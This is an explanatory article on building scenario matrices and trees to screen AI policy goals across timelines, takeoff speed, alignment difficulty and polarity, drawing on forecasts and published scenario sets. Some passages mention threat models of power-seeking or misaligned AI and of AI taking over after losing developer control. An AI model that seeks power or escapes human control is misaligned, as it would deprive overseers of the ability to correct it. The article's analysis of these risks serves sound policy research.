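# Scenario matrices for AI policy: crossing timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty to screen policy goals

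## What a scenario matrix is and why strategists use one

A scenario matrix is a grid or tree of several possible futures that planners use to judge how a proposed policy would fare in each. In AI policy, these futures usually concern transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Planners choose a few large uncertainties about it as axes, and each combination of values is a cell.

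The smallest useful scenario matrix has two axes with two values each. Suppose a strategist uses one axis for timelines, which are either short (transformative AI is about five years away) or long (about twenty). The other axis is whether alignment, which means making very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, is easy or hard. The strategist is deciding whether to campaign for a licensing regime, under which a national regulator must approve the most capable AI systems before anyone may deploy them. Assume that passing the law, hiring the engineers and agreeing on the tests takes eight years.

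| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | The regime comes too late, but developers' own methods mostly suffice | Some benefit: the regulator catches careless developers, at a cost in delay |
| **Hard alignment** | The regime comes too late, and nothing holds back unsafe systems | Large benefit: the regulator can block systems that nobody knows how to make safe |

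In this invented case, licensing fails in every cell of the left-hand column, and it fails worst where a regulator would have mattered most. Two people can agree on how licensing works and still disagree about campaigning for it, because one expects a five-year timeline and the other a twenty-year one. Strategists can also use the table to look for improvements. If an existing agency could start a more limited version of licensing within two years, under powers it already holds, the proposal would have some value in the left-hand column too.

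Strategists cross the axes, rather than consider each uncertainty separately, because a judgement about one axis can reverse depending on the value of another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that uses scenario planning in its work on AI risk, makes this argument in an essay on the method. Taken separately, twenty years of preparation looks better than five, and easy alignment looks better than hard. But if alignment is easy, a later arrival may not be better, since the technology might do more good than harm and delay would only postpone the good.

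### The four usual uncertainties

Most strategists ask first about *timelines*, meaning how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of capability. The level has to be stated because people who expect much the same future can give very different dates if they use different thresholds.

*Takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to go from a stated human-level threshold to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, governments will face the change with the laws and staff they already have. If it takes a decade, they can correct their mistakes along the way.

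*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. If ordinary engineering is enough, much of the remaining danger comes from people who misuse working systems, but if it isn't, even a careful developer can lose control of its AI.

*Polarity* is whether one actor (unipolar) or several (multipolar) hold the most powerful AI. A sole leader can slow down without anyone overtaking it, while several rivals have to agree to slow down and then check that the others are keeping the agreement.

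The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* calls uncertainties of this sort "strategic parameters" and explains that they determine which interventions are necessary or even viable, so differing views about them underlie many policy disputes. The review classes timelines, trajectories and alignment difficulty as technical parameters, and who develops and deploys advanced AI as a deployment parameter. It also lists governance parameters, such as public trust in developers and existing regulation, which the usual four axes leave out. These affect whether a policy can work at all. The four axes are therefore a selection from a longer list, and planners who keep many more parameters need a way to generate scenarios other than a grid.

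### Goals, strategies and theories of victory

Strategists normally use the cells to test policy goals. A policy goal is a nearer-term governance aim, such as mandatory audits or readiness for a pause, that people pursue because it should improve the final outcome. A broad strategy is an actor's general approach, such as keeping development slow enough for safety research to keep up, and it connects many policy goals.

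A theory of victory is an account of how the world finally avoids catastrophe. For example, states might agree on strong international regulation and enforce it, or alignment might turn out to be easy and developers might apply the solution everywhere. Convergence Analysis argues that such a theory should be plausible, actionable and sustainable. It illustrates sustainability with a constant 1% annual chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. A policy that lowers annual risk to a steady level therefore delays the danger, but victory requires the risk to keep falling.

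Planners tend to test goals because goals are specific enough to succeed or fail in a particular cell. A theory of victory often assumes a particular cell. For example, one that relies on easy alignment doesn't help where alignment is hard. Strategists call a goal robust when it performs acceptably in many or all cells, but the term means little unless they specify what counts as acceptable and how many cells are required.

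### From Shell to AI policy

The method came to AI from business, which had taken it from military planning. Pierre Wack led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. He borrowed the idea of scenarios from Herman Kahn, who had used them at the RAND Corporation to think about nuclear war. Before the oil shock of 1973, Wack's team presented Shell's managers with futures in which exporting countries restricted supply and the price rose steeply. He wanted the managers to rethink a business they had run for decades on the expectation of cheap, plentiful oil, and cared less about assigning odds to those futures.

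The two-by-two grid came later, through Global Business Network, a consultancy co-founded in 1987 by Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s. Its consultants helped standardize a simple procedure in which planners pick the two forces that are most important and most uncertain, cross them, and write a story for each quadrant. Critics object that two axes leave out too much, but the format has lasted. For *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) asked foreign policy experts about two dimensions of AI in 2035, the distribution of the most advanced capabilities and the form of governance around them, and illustrated the article with a scatterplot on a two-by-two grid. The experts disagreed on almost everything, though nearly all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace.

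Scenario methods suit deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the values at stake. A planner who has good probabilities can use them and skip much of the exercise, so the case for a matrix in AI policy depends a good deal on how well people can forecast AI.

### Why forecasting has not made the method unnecessary

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022,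 then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Forecasts should change with the evidence, but these also change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which they would assign a given probability, and the other half for the probability they would assign to a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. The date by which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A planner could therefore use this one survey to defend a matrix with no short-timelines column or one with almost nothing but short timelines.

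Formal models don't narrow the range of timelines much. Grace and colleagues list several modelling approaches, with median dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The survey's respondents were also uncertain about takeoff. They were asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, and the median respondent thought it about as likely to be right as wrong.

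AI experts and practised forecasters still disagreed about AI risk after months of debate, even though the debate let each group draw on expertise it may have lacked. The Forecasting Research Institute held the debate as part of a tournament between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear risk, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on shorter-range questions. The institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading each other. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for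 the source of the dispute. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' forecast of 0.12%.

The institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the track record gives no general reason to side with either. On AI, however, the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that participants underestimated progress and that superforecasters did so most. This is some evidence against the sceptics' views on timelines, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, which depends on alignment and politics as well as speed.

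Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most forecasts. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

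Todd's scoring supports planning for earlier dates than the consensus, but it doesn't show precisely how much earlier, because the errors varied with the forecaster and the subject. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, while most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised that to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70–90% from another post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which also published their grading. In early 2025, readers had no agreed way to tell that the outcome would fall between the superforecasters' predictions and those in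 *AI 2027*, and closer to *AI 2027*.

Forecasting may become more useful for policy as AI forecasters improve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and do so cheaply. But policymakers need to know what would happen *if* a government adopted a measure. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may be most likely to impose audits just after a serious accident, so a forecaster could rightly expect more trouble in worlds with audits than in worlds without them, and a careless reader would conclude that audits cause the trouble. The institute is studying how well AI forecasters distinguish causation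 from correlation in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. AI forecasters also remain weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

If these tools improve, planners will have better probabilities to attach to the cells, but they will still need to work out what a policy would do in each one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked. It points out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising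 around a single date.

### How a grid can hide a forecast

A serious objection to this method is that a strategist who declines to state probabilities may be relying on them anyway. In the table above, licensing helps in two cells out of four. Anyone who reads that as "works about half the time" has implicitly given long timelines a 50% chance. If we add a third column for transformative AI forty years away, licensing helps in four cells out of six and looks more robust, though neither the world nor the policy has changed. Leaving a future out of the table is also a forecast, since it treats that future as too unlikely to plan for.

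Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. The analogy is a fair argument for preparing for unlikely events, but calling a scenario "plausible" is already a judgement of probability, and a defence ministry with a limited budget has to rank its contingencies. Convergence Analysis similarly concedes that few strategies will work in every scenario and that someone must therefore eventually decide which scenarios are likelier.

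The matrix can reduce how much planners have to agree on. If one goal does at least as well as another in every cell, with no greater drawbacks, they can prefer it without estimating probabilities. In other cases, a rough threshold is enough. Suppose licensing has a benefit of 10 units if timelines are long and none if they are short, and has drawbacks worth 2 units either way. It is then worth pursuing whenever the chance of long timelines is above 20%, so someone who puts that chance at 30% and someone who puts it at 90% can both support it. This works only when everyone's estimate is on the same side of the threshold. The two groups in the institute's follow-up, at 20% and 0.12%, would still disagree about a measure that is worth pursuing only if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 1%.

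## Choosing the uncertainties and building the grid or tree

Planners can only test a goal in the futures they have thought to include, so they begin by listing the uncertainties that might matter and deciding which to keep. An uncertainty should be an axis if changing its value would change which goal they choose. Suppose a ministry is choosing between mandatory audits and a licensing regime. It can move one uncertainty from one end of its range to the other, hold the rest at middle values, and see whether the better goal changes. If licensing is better at both ends, that uncertainty doesn't need an axis, however important it is in other respects. Since some uncertainties matter only in combination, the ministry should then repeat the test with the others at more extreme values.

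Planners also have to separate uncertainties from choices. Convergence Analysis notes that parameters range from rigid features of the world, such as how general intelligence relates to agency, to the state of current policy, such as whether international AI safety standards exist. Some actors may be able to change parameters that others must take as given. A small company can use the existence of international standards as an axis, but a government negotiating those standards should treat them as a goal. Otherwise it will test its proposal in scenarios where the proposal has already succeeded or failed.

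The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has described its own selection in detail. For a set of AI scenarios completed in April 2025, its team began with 25 parameters that could alter major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. The team then kept the nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The remaining nine are yes-or-no questions:

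- Can AI agents reliably do ordinary paid cognitive work?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does an alignment method work even on systems too advanced for humans to check?
- Does the leading American developer lead its Chinese rival by less than a year?
- Does one developer lead all others by at least a year?
- Can anyone download very powerful models?
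- Are the American and Chinese governments racing each other for a decisive advantage?
- Does a binding international agreement restrict development?

Of the four usual axes, the team kept alignment difficulty almost unchanged, split polarity into several separate questions, and dropped takeoff speed. They considered a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a month, but set it aside as an upstream cause that mostly raises the chance of misalignment. That choice is questionable for testing governance goals, because a takeoff lasting weeks would leave governments no time to legislate even if alignment went well.

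The number of surviving axes limits the choice of structure. A full grid of *k* axes with *m* values each has *m*^*k* cells. Four axes make 16 cells with two values each and 81 with three, while six axes make 64 and 729. Convergence Analysis says planners can usually reason through the combinations directly with up to about four to six parameters. Six is realistic only if most axes have two values, since scoring ten goals in 729 cells would take 7,290 judgements.

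### One axis

One axis can be enough for a narrow question. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), published in an International Monetary Fund magazine, the economist Anton Korinek varied only the timeline to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform all the tasks of the human brain. In his first scenario, business as usual, AI raises productivity much as the internet did. In the second, it advances gradually to AGI over about 20 years, and in the third it takes about five. In slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he shortened the third timeline to three to five years and gave each scenario a probability above 10%.

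One axis suits Korinek's question because he is mainly concerned with what happens to workers. He describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which AGI makes output grow faster but labour loses. A finance ministry that accepts this needs to know how long it has to change taxes and benefits. Stating the 10% probability floor is also sensible, because it gives the ministry a reason to prepare for all three scenarios without having to agree on which is most likely.

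The AI company Anthropic used alignment difficulty as the only axis in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. It wanted to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a system is. Convergence Analysis quotes Anthropic's account of what each would achieve in three cases. In the optimistic case, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems, and the measurements show that those systems are safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques may avert catastrophe, and the measurements are essential to keeping the risk low. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, which is a sign that the problem is insoluble, and Anthropic can use the measurements to convince others of this.

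On this axis, measuring safety looks like the more robust aim, since it is useful in every case. But in the pessimistic case, convincing evidence prevents a catastrophe only if the people who see it can stop building the systems. That depends on how many rivals are building the same systems and how much time remains, which the axis doesn't include. A company may reasonably leave out both factors when choosing research projects, but a government must consider them when deciding whether to rely on the company's measurements.

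### Two axes, and when to cross them

Convergence Analysis crossed Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of alignment difficulty to make a grid of nine cells. Suppose, using invented scores, that moving AGI from five years away to twenty improves the outcome by 10 points in the pessimistic case and by 2 in the intermediate case, but worsens it by 3 in the optimistic case, where alignment is easy. A planner who looks only at timelines and weights the three cases equally would find that delay improves the outcome by 3 points on average. The grid shows that most of the benefit comes from the pessimistic case and that delay does harm in the optimistic one.

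In AI policy, the value of having twenty years instead of five often differs from row to row, because it depends on what people need the time for. When it does, the planner can't study the axes separately and add up the results.

### Many variables, one at a time

Hua and Belfield asked whether EU competition law could still restrain AI developers under different paths of AI development. By Convergence Analysis's count, they used five variables. Four have three possible values each: the most important input to AI progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems, and the number of leading actors. The fifth has six values, which describe whether these actors are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

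They took the variables one at a time instead, which reduced the work to 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 judgements. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a shorter version on a legal blog, adds technical architecture as a sixth variable and keeps the same approach. It concludes that competition law would remain a strong tool in some scenarios and become much weaker in others.

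This approach is good for finding individual ways a law could fail, but eighteen separate judgements can't show whether two manageable problems become unmanageable together. For instance, rapid development may matter little to a competition authority if there are many developers, because a dominant firm could soon lose its position without the authority's help. It may matter a great deal if there is only one developer, because that firm could entrench itself before the authority finished its investigation.

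Hua and Belfield could have examined every pair of values from different variables. This would have taken 126 judgements, which is a lot of work but far less than assessing 486 full scenarios, and it would have shown them which combinations cause problems. Methods for handling larger numbers of variables also save work by examining pairs.

### General Morphological Analysis

General Morphological Analysis is a method for problems with many dimensions that people can't easily put numbers on. In its usual form, planners work through four steps:

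1. They list the dimensions and the possible values of each.
2. They compare each value with every value in the other dimensions and mark the pairs that can't both be true.
3. They delete every full combination that contains a marked pair.
4. They group the survivors into a few scenarios.

The second step, the cross-consistency assessment, makes the method practical because planners check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. With four dimensions of four values each, they check 96 pairs to screen 256 combinations, and the saving grows rapidly as they add dimensions. However, the check can miss some impossible combinations, because three values may be compatible in every pair and still be impossible together.

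Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a variant of the method to AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 14 dimensions covering the technology, the competition around it and the means of controlling it. They count 47 values in all, but their calculation uses 46. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations. Some pairs of values are inconsistent. For example, AI cannot stay roughly as capable as it is now (a value for capability) and also leap to superintelligence within days (a value for transition). Both dimensions have four values, so ruling out that one pair removes a sixteenth of the total, or 944,784 combinations.

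Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate how likely each value was and how large its impact would be, instead of going through the surviving combinations by hand. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. In *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for participants, Kilian explained that people would rate single elements and the model would combine them. The team removed redundant and inconsistent pairs and averaged the ratings within each remaining pair. For example, human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53.

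After mapping which values were correlated, the researchers ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups by their closeness to each group's centre, with 1,120 pairs and four groups. They then matched the values to the groups by score and wrote a narrative for each group.

| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | Takeoff | Who has it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
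| Balancing Act | Over 40 years | Slow | Widely available | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | 20–40 years | Moderate | Several large companies | Change too fast for institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 20–40 years | Unexpected | Networks of interacting AI agents | Misaligned goals |
| Emergence | Under 20 years | Fast | One company or state programme | AI that seeks power |

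The procedure makes a huge space of combinations readable, but the averaged ratings don't measure how likely a combination is. A combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, so the AGI pair above could have a probability of at most 0.51, but its score is 0.53. The individual ratings don't behave like probabilities either. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI within 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to more than 40 years. These options cover nearly everything and barely overlap, so their probabilities should add up to about 100%, but the ratings add up to 151%.

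Grouping by score also affects which futures are included. Kilian and colleagues report that the algorithm separated values from the lowest scores to the highest, so the scenarios run roughly from mild to severe. The short timeline appears only alongside fast takeoff, centralised control and an arms race. None of the four scenarios lets a planner test how a policy would fare if advanced AI arrived soon and several companies had it. Kilian and colleagues meant to outline the breadth of plausible futures, and their list of dimensions does this better than their final scenarios.

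Convergence Analysis also objects that the scenarios are only as informative as the expert forecasts behind them. Causal models instead handle many variables by mapping how each affects the others, but they need a great deal of work before anyone can use them. The pairwise check is probably the most useful part of Kilian and colleagues' method for a policy team, because it doesn't require a survey or an algorithm.

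### Trees

A grid combines every value of each axis with every value of the others, even when one question arises only after a certain answer to another. Three yes-or-no questions therefore make eight cells. But if each question arises only when the answer to the previous one is yes, there are four possible endings. Planners can draw these as a tree, which also shows the order of events.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) drew a tree with four main scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence before researchers know how to control it.

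| Scenario | What leads into it | What it depends on | Where it may lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Governments leave the main decisions to AI companies | AI not becoming too important militarily or economically | Any of the other three |
| US National Project | Washington takes charge in order to outpace rivals | A lasting lead, tight security and AI that obeys its developers | A US-led world regime, or a retreat to a halt |
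| Threat of Sabotage | States fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage | Each state seeing and disrupting the other's projects in time | A monitored agreement, or war |
| Off Switch and Halt | States agree that they must be able to stop dangerous AI | Verification, control of chips and lasting political will | Cautious development once it is safe |

MIRI's *Summary* describes Light-Touch as close to the situation in April 2026. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, because they expect governments to step in when private companies build systems that affect national security. What happens next depends mainly on whether the United States tries to win outright, whether its rivals can stop it, and whether governments will accept joint limits. Once states have built the off switch, they could use it in response to an AI disaster or without waiting for one. MIRI expects a short pause first,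 which would give governments time to arrange a long moratorium.

The branch where mutual sabotage keeps AI development slow depends on security staying within a narrow range. AI projects need enough security to keep out terrorists and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but not so much that rival states can't observe and disrupt them, because then the threat of sabotage stops working. A planner could miss this range if the grid's only options for security were "weak" and "strong".

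The tree is well suited to preparing for changes of course. Barnett and Scher used its four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions and noted which questions would help in several scenarios. For example, trends in the computing power that leading AI systems require matter in all four, so research on them is useful before anyone knows which scenario will occur.

It is less suited to an impartial comparison, because it assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so a reader can't use it to compare how often each route ends badly. Barnett and Scher themselves call it rough and simplified. They compare the risks in separate ratings, where the US National Project rates high for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. But they treat loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would rate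 that risk lower, but might still reject the project because of the risks of war and authoritarian rule. Splitting the branch by alignment difficulty would show readers how much of the verdict depends on treating loss of control as the default.

### Sets of written scenarios

Many planners publish a small set of stories instead of a grid. The Centre for Future Generations did this, using a form of morphological analysis to develop them. Its nine yes-or-no parameters make 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations containing pairs or triplets of values that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest by judgement into about ten types. Checking triplets catches some conflicts that pairwise checks miss. For instance, the team ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, but only where no international agreement coordinates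 development.

Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the set. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The ten published scenarios fall into five clusters. The set is partly a tree, because some scenarios share their opening years and then split at a particular event.

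The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. It did this because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because it thought such futures unlikely. Anyone who tests policies with these scenarios will therefore tend to overrate restrictions on open-weight models, because the set lacks futures in which those models do little harm.

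In all ten of its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations expects rapid social change, whatever AI capabilities the scenario assumes, and rule-making that takes years while the technology changes in months. It therefore recommends more technical expertise throughout government, faster ways of revising policy, and foresight work that includes quantified projections. The conclusion carries some weight because it holds even in the slow-progress cluster, but ten scenarios from one team can share an assumption without confirming it. The team also concludes that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, although it declined to assign likelihoods to the scenarios. The effects that existing AI already has on jobs, media and trade support that claim better than the scenarios do.

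RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures built around power between states. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development by multiple actors.

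A defence official can quickly grasp these futures and ask what the United States would need in each. They are harder to use for testing a policy meant to determine who wins, because the first two already specify the winner. The official has to look at the causes of each outcome, such as how centralised development is, and ask whether the policy would change them.

### Which structure to use

A grid of two to four axes, with two or three values on each, is the best default for comparing policy goals. Analysts score every goal against the same combinations of values, and a critic can point to the exact cell where a score seems wrong. One axis is better when a single organisation's decision depends mostly on one uncertainty, and it also makes a quick first draft for a grid with more axes.

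With five or six axes, planners should give each axis two values where possible and strike out pairs of values that can't occur together before scoring anything. With more axes, a full grid is useful mainly as a list to search for the combinations in which a favoured goal would do worst. If planners have a computer model of the problem, they can run it many times to find those conditions systematically, a technique known as scenario discovery. They should be more cautious about letting an algorithm choose a few representative futures, since the cases in which a policy would fail may not be representative.

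A tree is better than a grid when the order of events changes which options remain, as it does for a government deciding when to build the means to halt AI. Written scenarios suit officials who need to imagine a future in enough detail to notice practical problems, such as deciding which agency would act first. They are poor evidence that a policy is robust unless they are published with a list of the combinations they leave out.

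Planners can combine trees and grids. A government might draw a short tree up to its next big decision, such as whether to take over AI development, and then build a small grid for each branch. If it takes over, the size of its lead and the difficulty of alignment would be natural axes. If it leaves development to companies, the number of leading companies might matter more than the government's lead, so a single set of axes would fit neither branch well.

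## Setting the levels on each axis and removing unlikely combinations

Two planners can fill in the same grid while imagining different futures if its levels are labelled only with words such as "short", "fast" and "hard". Planners therefore need to define each level by something observable, so that people who expected different outcomes could later agree on which one occurred. They then need to work out which combinations of levels are likely enough to keep.

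### Timelines need a capability and a date

A forecast like "AGI by 2030" isn't testable until someone specifies what the AI must be able to do. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, restates Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be tested. The writer also wishes Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, so that readers could check the forecast before its final date.

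Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use three such milestones: Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives dates for a version of AGI defined by the share of jobs it could do.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
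| Top-expert-dominating AI | In nearly every kind of mental work, AI matches or beats the best human specialists |
| AGI (Alexander) | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |

The right milestone depends on the policy goal. A rule to stop companies losing control of their own systems needs an early milestone, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, because the danger could arise inside a laboratory before any customer uses the system. An employment ministry cares more about when businesses adopt AI. Alexander gives a 50% chance that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. A ministry that plans around the capability date could therefore be a decade early.

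Planners can choose the dates by asking when each goal would start to work. The licensing regime in the earlier example takes eight years to set up, and the limited version under an existing agency takes two. If work on both began in December 2026, the limited version would be ready at the end of 2028 and the full regime at the end of 2034. The natural columns for comparing them are therefore "before 2029", "2029–2034" and "after 2034". Another division at 2040 would add cells but wouldn't help compare the proposals, because both would be ready by then.

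### Why timeline levels go stale

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) compares three broad strategies across timelines and alignment difficulty. It classes timelines under five years as short, 5 to 20 years as moderate and over 20 years as long. Korinek's 2023 scenarios contrasted five years with about twenty. When the *Analysis* came out in December 2024, "under five years" meant before the end of 2029. Someone who reuses the label in December 2026 will take it to mean before the end of 2031. Calendar dates avoid this problem, but planners still have to revise the dates as forecasts change.

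Forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved earlier again in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their full ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Median, April | Median, August | 10th to 90th percentile, August |
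|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | No figure | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These three people share a model and much of their evidence, yet their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Their favourite simple method depends heavily on measuring current coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

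Current uplift is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, while a study by METR, which tests AI capabilities, found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and 1.2 gives May 2029.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65%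 chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much, so a planner testing a pause can't treat them as fixed.

Other forecasters also moved their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He also covers the many sceptics in a separate section. Tadepalli (2026), another sceptic, writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he has grown less comfortable with his position in an earlier explainer, which largely confirmed METR's findings. He argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that matches experts in everything,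 because it may require data that is slow to collect in some fields.

Tadepalli is right that METR's evidence doesn't cover this step. The evidence is strong enough to make "before 2029" a main column in a grid based on the Superhuman AI Researcher. In a grid based on top-expert-dominating AI, the later columns should keep more of the probability. Someone who shares the philosopher Toby Ord's preference for broad probability distributions for arrival dates would keep the later columns in both grids.

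Planners also need to say who will decide whether a threshold has been crossed. No company will actually have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so the Automated Coder test relies on someone's judgement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming both stronger and harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete checks. They would revise long-timeline assumptions once AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

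### Takeoff needs a start, an end and a duration

The same person can expect a fast or a slow takeoff depending on which endpoint is used. Alexander forecasts the time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to several later milestones. His median is four years to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten, and ten years to AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. A grid that counts takeoffs of under five years as fast would put his median view in the fast row under the first endpoint and the slow row under the second.

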